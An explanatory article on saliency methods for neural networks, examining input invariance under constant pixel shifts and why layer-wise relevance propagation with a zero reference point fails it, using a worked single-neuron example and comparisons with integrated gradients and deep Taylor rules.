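# Input invariance of saliency methods and the zero reference point in layer-wise relevance propagation

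## What do saliency methods compute, and what is a reference point?

A saliency method scores each part of a neural network's input by its importance for the network's output. For a network that classifies a photograph as a cat, the method assigns a number to every pixel. Drawn as an image, these numbers form a heatmap that highlights the important regions. Developers use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something incidental in the background. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) adds that when a network predicts a medical condition from a scan, the scores could show the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction.

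We can't check these scores against known correct ones, because we don't know exactly how a network arrives at its output. Researchers have therefore proposed properties that a trustworthy method ought to have. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) added input invariance, which requires, roughly, that the scores stay the same when someone adds a constant to every input and alters the network to cancel it. The paper reported that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a widely used method, fails this test when it measures contributions from a reference point of zero. The result depends on a few definitions, most of which can be illustrated with a single neuron.

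### A neuron and its gradient

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which does a small calculation on the numbers that reach it from the layer below. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number, the bias. With the inputs written as a vector x and the weights as a vector w, the result is the pre-activation

z = w·x + b

where w·x stands for the sum of the products. The neuron then applies a non-linear function to z. In most of the networks in this literature that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the examples.

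Suppose a neuron takes two pixels as input, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and has weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −0.5. For x = (0.5, 0), a grey pixel next to a black one, z = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since z is positive, the ReLU outputs 0.5.

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the change in the output per unit of change in that pixel. An active neuron, meaning one with positive z, has a gradient equal to its weights, here (2, 1), while a neuron with negative z has a gradient of zero. In a deep network, the chain rule multiplies the weights along each path of active neurons from input to output and adds up the products. The bias does not appear in the gradient, but it helps determine which neurons are active.

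### Gradients, signals and attributions

Kindermans and colleagues sort saliency methods into three families. One family, gradient methods, plots the slopes or their squares. These measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the output. In the example, the black pixel has a slope of 1 but contributes nothing to the output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a car detector, where sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

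Signal methods try to recover the input pattern that activated a neuron. The two older ones, DeConvNet and Guided Backprop, send the output backwards through the weights much as the gradient calculation does, but they handle ReLUs differently. The ordinary gradient stops at any neuron that was inactive in the forward pass. DeConvNet ignores which neurons were inactive and sets negative values to zero on the way back. Guided Backprop stops at inactive neurons and also sets negative values to zero. A purely linear model has no ReLUs, so both methods return the weights. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) regards that as a defect, because a trained neuron's weights depend heavily on what the neuron has to cancel out (the distractor) and so need not resemble what it detects (the signal). The paper's own signal method, PatternNet, estimates the direction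 of the signal from data.

Attribution methods divide the output itself among the input features. Their scores should satisfy completeness, meaning they add up either to the output or to the difference between the output and the output at a reference input. These two sums are nearly the same when the output at the reference input is near zero.

Completeness is a sensible requirement, but it rules out few methods. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two absurd methods that satisfy it. One divides the output equally among all the pixels, whatever the image, and the other assigns the entire output to the first pixel.

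### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method multiplies each slope by the value of the pixel:

s = ∂f/∂x ⊙ x

Here f is the network's output and ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. For the example neuron, the scores are (2 × 0.5, 1 × 0) = (1, 0). The black pixel now scores zero, as one might hope, but the scores add up to 1 and the output is 0.5. The difference of −0.5 is the bias. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and gradient times input is complete, as Montavon and colleagues explain in their tutorial. Most real networks have biases, so the sum of the pixel scores differs from the output by the amount the biases contribute.

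*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the example neuron, the estimate is a drop of 1, but the actual drop is 0.5 because the ReLU's output cannot go below zero. The method therefore implicitly compares the image with an input of all zeros, even though the formula does not include a reference input.

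A reference point is the input against which a method measures contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a "baseline" and justify it by the way people assign blame. When people hold one cause responsible for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. The baseline represents the cause's absence. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and, for text, a zero vector in place of the words' numerical representations.

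Their method, integrated gradients, makes the baseline x₀ explicit:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the slope of the output with respect to pixel i along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in pixel i. In practice, a sum over a few dozen to a few hundred steps approximates the integral. The averaging handles functions that level off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1.

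For the example neuron and a black baseline, the neuron is inactive over the first half of the path and active over the second. The average slope for the grey pixel is therefore 1 instead of 2, and the scores are (0.5, 0), which add up to the output. If the baseline is instead (0, 1), with the second pixel white, the neuron's output at the baseline is 0.5, the same as its output for the image. The scores become (1, −1), which add up to zero, the difference between the two outputs. The black pixel's score has changed from 0 to −1 even though the neuron and the image are the same. Both sets of scores are correct relative to their baselines. The method doesn't specify which baseline to use, so Kindermans and colleagues treat it as a setting that the user must choose.

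### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP. The method starts at the output neuron, whose relevance is its value. It divides that relevance among the neurons that feed the output, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. At each step, the relevance passed down should equal the relevance received.

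This leaves open how a neuron should share its relevance out. Bach and colleagues were explicit that they had defined LRP by a set of constraints and not as one algorithm, so that different rules with different results could qualify. Their first rule shares relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the pre-activation. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

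from it, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between them and zⱼ includes the bias. The usual name is the z-rule; some later papers write LRP-0.

For the example neuron, z and R are both 0.5. The grey pixel contributed 2 × 0.5 = 1 to z, so it receives a relevance of 1/0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The black pixel receives 0. The bias contributed −0.5 and receives −0.5. These scores add up to 0.5 only if the bias is counted separately, and a heatmap doesn't show its relevance because it has no pixel for the bias. Bach and colleagues allow the user to spread the bias's relevance over the inputs instead. An equal split would change the pixel scores from (1, 0) to (0.75, −0.25), so the black pixel would count as negative evidence.

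When zⱼ is close to zero, dividing by it can make the shares arbitrarily large. The same paper gives two remedies. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the magnitude of the denominator, which loses some relevance at each step. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately for positive and negative contributions, with adjustable weights for the two.

### The deep Taylor rule

Researchers at first chose among such rules largely by trial and error. Montavon and colleagues set out to derive them from a principle they named deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a nearby point plus slope times distance. If the function is zero at that point, which they call a root point, the approximation is a sum with one term per input, and each term can serve as that input's score. Finding a suitable root point for a whole network is hard, so the method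 expands one neuron at a time and passes the results down the layers.

Kindermans and colleagues write the rule for one neuron with relevance r as

relevance of the inputs = w ⊙ (x − x₀) / (w·x) × r

The root point x₀ is the reference point, and it must satisfy w·x₀ = 0. The formula has no b because the bias is included in w as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so w·x here is the entire pre-activation.

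Setting x₀ = 0 gives w ⊙ x / (w·x) × r, which is the z-rule again. In this sense, LRP has a zero reference point. But Sixt and Landgraf (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that zero is not a valid root point in general, and the example neuron shows why. With both pixels at zero, its pre-activation is −0.5, so the ReLU is off and the slope is zero instead of (2, 1). Making the pre-activation zero with the pixels at zero would also require switching off the constant input that carries the bias, which changing the image cannot do.

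Other roots lead to other rules, and Montavon and colleagues choose the root based on the values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real number, they use the root nearest to x. This gives the w²-rule, which distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. If the inputs cannot be negative, as with the outputs of a ReLU layer, they restrict the search to non-negative roots and obtain the z⁺-rule, which uses only the positive weights. The zᴮ-rule covers pixels with a fixed minimum and maximum. PatternAttribution, a later addition to the framework, estimates the root point from data.

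For the example neuron the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Reference point | Grey pixel | Black pixel | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | zero, implicitly | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| z-rule | zero | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | none | 0 |
| w²-rule | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
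| z⁺-rule | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The w²-rule's root contains a pixel darker than black, which is the sort of thing the restricted rules exist to prevent.

Practitioners often mix rules, for instance using the z⁺-rule in convolutional layers and the z-rule in the fully connected layers near the output. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a paper on climate and weather models, treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification. A result about one rule therefore need not hold for a network explained with another. Below, "LRP" alone means the z-rule in every layer.

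### Why the z-rule equals gradient times input

In the table the z-rule and gradient times input give both pixels the same scores. This holds for whole networks too, provided they contain only ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest of a group of values) and the biases count as inputs. Follow the relevance that runs from the output neuron k through a hidden neuron j to pixel i. Two applications of the z-rule give

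(xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × (xⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ

If neuron j is active, its output xⱼ equals zⱼ and the two cancel. The output neuron's relevance Rₖ is its own value zₖ, so those cancel too. That leaves xᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ, and summing over all hidden neurons gives xᵢ times the gradient of the output with respect to pixel i. An inactive neuron has xⱼ = 0, so it receives no relevance, and it also blocks the gradient. Max-pooling sends both relevance and gradient to the largest value in the group. Shrikumar and colleagues gave this argument in 2016, and Kindermans, Müller and colleagues extended it by induction to any number of layers in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (2016).

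The cancellation is exact only if there is no stabilising ε and the explanation starts from the output before any final softmax or sigmoid, the functions that turn scores into probabilities. If the starting relevance differs from zₖ, every relevance score changes by the same factor, and the heatmap keeps its shape. Using a different activation function has a larger effect. With the hyperbolic tangent, the relevance formula contains the ratio xⱼ/zⱼ where the gradient contains the slope of the curve at zⱼ, and the two are not equal. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) therefore limits the equivalence to networks that use only ReLU activations.

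Within those limits, the z-rule's backward pass and a one-line multiplication produce the same heatmap, and both use zero as the reference point. The image that an input of zeros represents depends on how the user has encoded the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is black. Montavon and colleagues trained one of their digit classifiers on images coded from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and on that scale zero is dark grey.

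## What does input invariance require, and why ask for it?

MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, drawn in white on a black background. One programmer may store the pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and another from −1 (black) to 0 (white). The second version is the first with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and both show the same digits. Programmers often add or subtract a constant like this when they prepare data. If the heatmap for a handwritten 7 depended on the choice of scale, a reader couldn't tell which parts of it had to do with the 7.

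Kindermans and colleagues turned this into a test. They trained a network on the first version, adjusted a copy of it to handle the second, and compared the two networks' heatmaps. They released the paper as a preprint in November 2017, presented it at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference that year, submitted it to the 2018 ICLR conference, and published it as a book chapter in 2019.

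### Building network 2

Let m be the constant, a vector with one entry per pixel. The entries may all be equal, as with −1 everywhere, or differ from pixel to pixel. Each image x₁ becomes

x₂ = x₁ + m

The original network, network 1, would misread these images, because the weighted sum in every first-layer neuron changes by w·m. That amount is the same for every image, so a change in the bias can cancel it:

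b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The neuron's pre-activation is then what it was before:

w·x₂ + b₂ = w·x₁ + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x₁ + b₁

Each first-layer neuron has its own weights, so it needs its own correction. Nothing else in the network has to change, because the later layers depend on the image only through the first layer's outputs, which stay the same. The corrected copy is network 2.

The example neuron from before has weights (2, 1) and bias −0.5, and its input is the image (0.5, 0). Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives (−0.5, −1). The shift is m = (−1, −1), so w·m = −3 and the new bias is −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. The pre-activation is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × (−1) + 2.5 = 0.5, the same as for the original image.

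The two networks also have the same gradients, since they have the same weights and the same active neurons. For the example neuron, the gradient is (2, 1) in both networks.

Kindermans and colleagues calculated network 2's biases instead of retraining it, so both networks have the same accuracy, 98.3%. If they had trained network 2 from scratch on the shifted images, it would probably have ended up with different weights, and its heatmaps could then have differed because it had learned something different.

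### The requirement and the argument for it

Network 2 in effect subtracts the shift and then does what network 1 does:

f₂(x) = f₁(x − m)

Write A(f, x) for the scores that a saliency method gives to network f at input x. Input invariance under a constant shift means that

A(f₂, x + m) = A(f₁, x)

for every image x and every shift m. The gradient passes, as just shown. Guided Backprop passes too, because it uses only the weights and the list of active neurons.

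Input invariance matters because a heatmap is supposed to show how a network got from a picture to an output. Networks 1 and 2 receive the same picture, their neurons take the same values, their outputs are equal, and they respond equally to any small change in any pixel. Any difference between their heatmaps must therefore come from how the programmer stored the pixels, which isn't what the user wanted explained.

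One weakness of this argument is that the terms that add up to a first-layer pre-activation differ between the networks, even though the neurons' values are equal. In network 1, the grey pixel contributes 1, the black pixel 0 and the bias −0.5. In network 2, each pixel contributes −1 and the bias 2.5. A defender of LRP could reply that the z-rule reflects this real difference.

The strength of that defence depends on whether the split between pixels and bias is part of what we want explained. There is a good reason to think it isn't, because any constant the programmer adds changes the split, yet no experiment with pictures could detect the change. The two networks give the same output for any picture, provided each receives it on its own scale. This argument works if "what the model computes" means how the output depends on the picture, but not if it includes every product inside the first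 layer.

### How it differs from implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a similar-sounding axiom, implementation invariance. It requires identical attributions for any two functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give equal outputs for all inputs. They reason that crediting inputs for an output involves no reference to how the network is built. Training can also arrive at different parameter values for the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that scores that break the axiom may carry information about the architecture.

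Implementation invariance doesn't apply to networks 1 and 2, because they are not functionally equivalent. Given the same numbers (0.5, 0), the example neuron outputs 0.5 in network 1 and 2 × 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.5 in network 2. The outputs match only when network 2 gets the shifted version of the image.

A method can satisfy implementation invariance without input invariance, or the reverse. Gradient times input depends only on the function's slope and the input, so it satisfies implementation invariance, but Kindermans and colleagues found that it fails input invariance under a constant shift. In a ReLU network, the z-rule gives the same pixel scores as gradient times input, so it also satisfies the first property and fails the second. Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that break implementation invariance because it replaces gradients with ratios of finite differences, which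 don't obey the chain rule. That objection doesn't apply to the z-rule in a ReLU network.

Conversely, Guided Backprop passes the constant-shift test but fails implementation invariance. A linear neuron with weight 1 and the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) both compute f(x) = x for every x. At x = −1, Guided Backprop gives the linear neuron's input a score of 1. In the other network, only ReLU(−x) is active, and the signal that reaches it from the output is −1. Guided Backprop sets negative signals to zero, so the input's score is 0.

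Kindermans and colleagues say that the gradient and signal methods they tested may give different results for networks with different weights but identical predictions. This is wrong for the plain gradient, because two functions that are equal everywhere have equal gradients.

### Are the two networks different functions?

One could object that f₁ and f₂ are different functions, so they may have different explanations. On their own scales, the only valid image the two networks share has every pixel at 0, which is black for network 1 and white for network 2. A method that measures from zero therefore compares a digit with a black image for network 1 and with a white image for network 2. Because these are different comparisons, both answers could be correct.

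The usual argument for input invariance is that the two networks differ only by a change of coordinates, like a switch from Celsius to kelvin. Suppose a shop predicts its ice cream sales as 2 × temperature + 10, with the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20 °C, the model predicts 50 sales. The same temperature is 293.15 K, and the equivalent model for kelvin is 2 × temperature − 536.3, which also predicts 50. Gradient times input gives the temperature a score of 40 in the Celsius model and 586.3 in the kelvin model.

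The objection is correct that neither score is false. A score of 40 is the difference between this day and a day at freezing point, and 586.3 is the difference between this day and one at absolute zero. But the shopkeeper never chose to compare the day with absolute zero. That comparison follows from the unit, and someone who sees only the scores can't know that.

It helps to write the reference point out. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, define a baseline attribution method as a function of three things: the input, the baseline and the model. A consistent change of coordinates has to convert all three, which leads to a weaker requirement than input invariance:

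A(f₂, x + m, x₀ + m) = A(f₁, x, x₀)

Integrated gradients satisfies this for any baseline x₀. m cancels from the difference between input and baseline, and the slopes of f₂ along the shifted path equal those of f₁ along the original one. The scores differ only if the images are shifted and the baseline is not.

For methods with a reference point, input invariance constrains the choice of that point, which must shift with the data. If the user means "a black image", the baseline should be 0 on one scale and −1 on the other. The objection still has some merit where zero has a meaning of its own, as it does for a count, but the programmer's choice of pixel scale doesn't give zero such a meaning.

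Implementation invariance leads to a similar conclusion if we count the step that turns a picture into numbers as part of the model. The two systems then give the same output for every picture, so they are functionally equivalent, and the pixel scale is an implementation detail. Someone who accepts implementation invariance for the whole system has little reason to let the scale affect the heatmap.

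### One transformation or all of them?

The definition in the paper is much broader than the equation above. It requires a saliency method to "mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input". Read literally, this concerns a single model, and a single model is usually sensitive to a constant shift. If we add a constant to network 1's images without changing its biases, its outputs will generally change. The outputs stay the same only if we give the shifted images to network 2, whose biases correct for the shift.

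The requirement as worded also covers every transformation, while the experiments test only constant shifts. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, claiming only to have found at least one transformation that causes problems. They still call for research into which methods and reference points are reliable under all possible transformations.

Which methods pass depends heavily on the transformation. Suppose the programmer multiplies the first pixel by 10 and divides its weight by 10 to compensate. The example neuron now has weights (0.2, 1) and receives the image (5, 0), and its output is still 0.5. Its gradient changes from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1), so the two pixels swap ranks. Gradient times input is still (1, 0), because the two factors of 10 cancel. The gradient therefore fails under this rescaling and gradient times input passes, the reverse of what happens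 under a constant shift. Such rescaling is also common in practice, as when programmers divide each feature by its standard deviation.

If every pixel is multiplied by the same factor, say 255, the gradient's scores all shrink by that factor and the heatmap keeps the same pattern. The gradient therefore passes if the test requires only the same pattern, but fails if it requires equal scores.

Later writers have also used the term loosely. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) introduces input invariance with the example of an image that moves sideways, where the highlighted region should move with it. It then describes the constant-shift study under the same heading. Both operations are called "translation", but the heatmap should stay the same when a constant is added to the pixels.

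### Symmetries of a single model

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) define these two behaviours separately in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. They start with a network f whose output stays the same under a set of symmetries g, so that f(gx) = f(x). For example, a classifier of heart recordings might give the same answer when the signal is shifted in time, with whatever runs off one end reappearing at the other. An explanation e is invariant if e(gx) = e(x), and equivariant if e(gx) = g e(x). A saliency map should be equivariant here, since the important part of the recording moves with the signal. They measure equivariance by the cosine similarity between e(gx) and g e(x), averaged over the symmetries, so a perfectly equivariant method scores 1.

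This framework doesn't cover the constant shift, because it assumes a finite set of symmetries that act on the input by matrix multiplication. There are infinitely many possible shifts, and multiplying by a matrix can't add a nonzero constant to every input, because it always maps the zero vector to zero. The framework also applies to a single network, while Kindermans and colleagues compare two.

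But the reference point matters in both settings. For methods that use a baseline, Crabbé and van der Schaar prove equivariance if the symmetries only rearrange the parts of the input and each rearrangement leaves the baseline unchanged. Moving pixels around doesn't change a uniformly black image, but it generally does change a random baseline. In experiments, they found that two methods with random baselines, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, were not reliably equivariant. By the coordinate rule, the baseline has to transform along with the input, so a method can use the same baseline every time only if the transformation leaves it unchanged.

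The saliency scores did much worse on networks that are only approximately invariant, including image classifiers that mostly ignore rotations and reflections. During training, the networks' outputs remained almost invariant while their gradients lost their equivariance.

The outputs of Networks 1 and 2 match exactly for every image and its shifted copy, so their gradients must match too. When a network has merely learned to ignore something, such as a change in lighting, its outputs may be only nearly equal, and their gradients can still be very different. A heatmap that changes between them may then reflect a real difference in how the network responds, which is a serious obstacle to applying the broad definition in these cases.

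## Why does LRP with a zero reference point fail under a constant shift?

Gradient times input fails the constant-shift test because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, which the shift changes. LRP's z-rule gives the same scores in a ReLU network, so it fails too. To tell whether LRP's other rules also fail, we need to find the step that causes the failure.

### The last step down

Both networks give the same output for a picture, so LRP starts with the same relevance in each. At each layer, a rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it, using their values, the weights connecting them to it and sometimes its bias. For every neuron above the first hidden layer, these quantities are the same in both networks. Each neuron in the first hidden layer therefore receives the same relevance in both, whichever rules the user chooses for the layers above.

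That leaves the step from the first hidden layer to the pixels. Under the z-rule, pixel i in network 1 receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ / zⱼ

where the sum runs over the active neurons j of the first hidden layer. In network 2 the pixel's value is xᵢ + mᵢ, and everything else in the formula stays the same. The pixel's score therefore changes by

mᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼRⱼ / zⱼ

If the user applies the z-rule in every layer of a ReLU network, Rⱼ / zⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to neuron j. The sum is then the slope with respect to pixel i, and the change in the whole heatmap is

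m ⊙ ∂f/∂x

A pixel with zero gradient keeps its score of zero, and for a given shift, the scores change most at the pixels whose gradients are largest in magnitude. If the upper layers use other rules, the sum no longer equals the gradient, but the first formula for the change still holds.

The biases offset the change in the pixels' total relevance. Neuron j's bias receives relevance bⱼRⱼ / zⱼ. The shift changes the bias by −wⱼ·m, so the bias's relevance changes by −(wⱼ·m)Rⱼ / zⱼ. Summed over all neurons, these changes exactly cancel what the pixels gain. The total relevance is therefore the same in both networks, but it is divided differently between pixels and biases.

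For the example neuron, a shift of −1 turns the input (0.5, 0) into (−0.5, −1) and the bias −0.5 into 2.5. The z-rule gives these scores:

| | Grey pixel | Black pixel | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Network 2 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Change | −2 | −1 | +3 | 0 |

The pixel scores change by (−1, −1) ⊙ (2, 1), which matches the formula. In network 1, the grey pixel is the only evidence for the output. In network 2, both pixels are evidence against it and the bias outweighs them, but a heatmap shows only the pixel scores, so it omits the bias.

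Kindermans and colleagues say LRP fails because its scores depend on the input, and the two inputs differ by a constant. This can't be the whole reason, because some rules described below use the pixel values and still pass.

### Compared with black, compared with white

With a zero reference point, LRP compares the image with a black image in network 1 and with a white one in network 2. For any shift m, a reference point of zero in network 2 is equivalent to a reference point of −m in network 1.

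The bias scores fit this reading. A neuron's bias is its pre-activation when all its inputs are zero. For the example neuron, a black picture gives −0.5 and a white one gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, which are the biases of networks 1 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the bias and the actual pre-activation of 0.5, which is 1 starting from black and −2 starting from white. Both pixels contribute when starting from white because both are darker than white.

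In a deep network this works only approximately. The biases' total relevance is the output we'd get by extending the network's linear behaviour around the image being explained to a white image. The network's real output for white can differ, because a white image may activate different neurons.

Another problem with the zero reference is that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates this for Rectified Gradients, another method that multiplies by the input. The method left dark areas unhighlighted even when they were relevant to the class, and after the images were rescaled, it failed to highlight a different, arbitrary colour value instead. When MNIST images are scaled from −1 to 0, the fully white parts of a handwritten 7 have the value 0, so the z-rule gives them no relevance and assigns it all to the grey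 and black pixels.

*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients* proposes no longer multiplying by the input. For gradient times input, that would leave the plain gradient, which passes the shift test but whose values don't sum to the output.

Other fixed reference points fail in the same way as zero. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points in every layer stay fixed under small changes to the layer's input, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root, plus any relevance the root itself has. If the user keeps the same root for the pixels while the data shift, the distance changes by m, so the scores again change by m ⊙ gradient.

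### What happens to the bias

In the table above, the bias is one more contributor to the neuron, as it is in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

Other versions of LRP leave the bias out. The sample code in the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues sets the bias to zero before it computes the shares, so all the relevance goes to the pixels. The shift still changes the pixels' scores, even though it can no longer move relevance to the bias. In network 1 the two pixels contribute 1 and 0, so they receive (0.5, 0). In network 2 they contribute −1 and −1, so they receive (0.25, 0.25). The scores add up to 0.5 both times, but the black pixel's share rises from zero to half.

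Leaving out the bias can make the failure worse, because the denominator is then w·x, which changes with the shift. A uniform shift of −0.3 gives the example neuron scores of (2, −1.5), and a shift of −0.35 gives (−3, 3.5). At −1/3 the denominator is zero and the scores are undefined. With the bias included, the denominator is always 0.5 and the scores change steadily with the shift.

Spreading the bias's relevance equally over the inputs, an option Bach and colleagues give, also fails. The constant shift changes the example's scores from (0.75, −0.25) to (0.25, 0.25).

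Software packages also differ in how they handle biases, so two LRP heatmaps of the same network can differ even before anyone shifts the data. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compares two packages on a network with a single neuron, with weight 1, bias −0.25 and input 1, whose output is 0.75. Under the αβ-rule with α = 1, innsight gives the input a relevance of 0.75 and innvestigate gives it 1. With α = 2, the relevances are 1.5 and 2. The likely reason is that innvestigate counts the negative bias among the positive contributions.

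### Is zero a root at all?

The deep Taylor derivation produces the version without the bias. To find the root for the z-rule, Montavon and colleagues start at the image and move in a straight line towards the all-zero input, stopping where the neuron's pre-activation reaches zero rather than going all the way. For the example neuron, this happens at (0.25, 0), halfway to black, and expanding around that point gives the scores (0.5, 0).

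The search only works if there is a root between zero and the input. Montavon and colleagues guarantee one by requiring the bias to be zero or negative, so that the neuron is off when all its inputs are zero. Network 2 has a bias of 2.5, so its neuron is on at zero, and there is no root between zero and the image (−0.5, −1). The formula still returns numbers, but they correspond to a root beyond the image, at (−0.625, −1.25), where the second pixel is below the value for black.

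The rule fails even under the conditions it was derived for. A defender of LRP could fairly object that the shift of −1 violates those conditions, so suppose we add 1 to every pixel instead. The image becomes (1.5, 1) and the bias becomes −3.5. The conditions now hold, because the bias is negative and a root lies on the line from the image to zero, yet the scores still change from (0.5, 0) to (0.375, 0.125).

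Sixt and Landgraf point out that the condition also does not make zero a valid root, because a neuron with a negative bias has zero slope there.

### Giving the biases scores of their own

If the shift moves credit between pixels and biases, one response is to report both. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from the fact that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into two sums:

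f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ

The second sum includes every bias in the network, including those implicit in batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. The full-gradient representation consists of the slope for each pixel, not multiplied by the pixel's value, and the term bₖ ∂f/∂bₖ for each bias.

A constant shift changes the first-layer bias part of the representation but leaves the pixel part and the later layers' bias terms the same. For the example neuron, the pixel part is (2, 1) in both networks, while the bias part is −0.5 in network 1 and 2.5 in network 2. The representation as a whole therefore fails input invariance, though a reader can see that the change is in the first-layer bias part.

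FullGrad, the heatmap that Srinivas and Fleuret build from this representation for convolutional networks, lacks that advantage. It takes the absolute values of a gradient-times-input map and of a map for each group of biases, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up. The shift changes the gradient-times-input map and the maps for the first-layer biases. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so these changes generally don't cancel.

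Srinivas and Fleuret also offer a more general explanation for failures like LRP's. A saliency map satisfies what they call weak dependence if its scores depend only on the network's weights and biases, and not on the particular image, as long as the same neurons stay active. They prove that no saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness in general. For example, a linear model of D pixels has D weights and one bias, and a map with only D scores can't represent all D + 1 parameters. They describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, and suggest that the fragility Kindermans and colleagues found in complete methods may be unavoidable.

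The theorem doesn't show this for constant shifts. The w²-rule divides relevance by the weights alone, so the example neuron's pixels receive the same scores, (0.4, 0.1), in both networks, and these add up to the output. The scores aren't weakly dependent, because a brighter image raises them, but the constant-shift test doesn't require weak dependence. It checks whether one picture gets the same scores in two networks, while weak dependence is about how scores change between pictures in one network.

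The share of the output that comes from the biases varies a lot between real networks. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, computed gradient times input for a photograph of a gazelle. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the pixel scores added up to only 1.12 out of an output of 18.3. For the same picture in VGG-16, an older classifier without batch normalisation, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, in *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, report a pixel total of 15.7 out of 23.7, with the first layer's biases contributing 0.097. They conclude that biases matter little in VGG-16 and that FullGrad's heatmaps look good because they combine information from many layers, rather than because of the biases.

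That conclusion mostly holds after a shift, because the later layers' figures don't depend on the pixel scale, though the first layer's does. Adding a constant vector m to the images changes the pixel total by the sum of mᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ and the first-layer bias total by the opposite amount, so a large enough shift can make the first-layer biases dominate.

Removing the biases doesn't permanently solve the problem either. Grabska-Barwińska reduced ResNet-50's biases to zero and retrained it, and the pixel scores for the gazelle then added up to the full output of 20.2. But if someone shifts the data afterwards, network 2 needs first-layer biases of −w·m to compensate, and the scores no longer add up to the output.

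### Which LRP rules pass?

The deep Taylor rules differ only in the direction in which they look for a root. Montavon and colleagues derive them all from one formula. If v is the direction of the search, a neuron with relevance R gives input i

Rᵢ = vᵢwᵢ / (v·w) × R

The constant shift doesn't change the weights w or the relevance R, so a rule is input invariant if the shift also leaves its search direction v unchanged. The z-rule fails because it uses v = x, and the shift changes x. The z⁺-rule fails for the same reason, although it uses x only for inputs with positive weights. The w²-rule is input invariant because it uses v = w.

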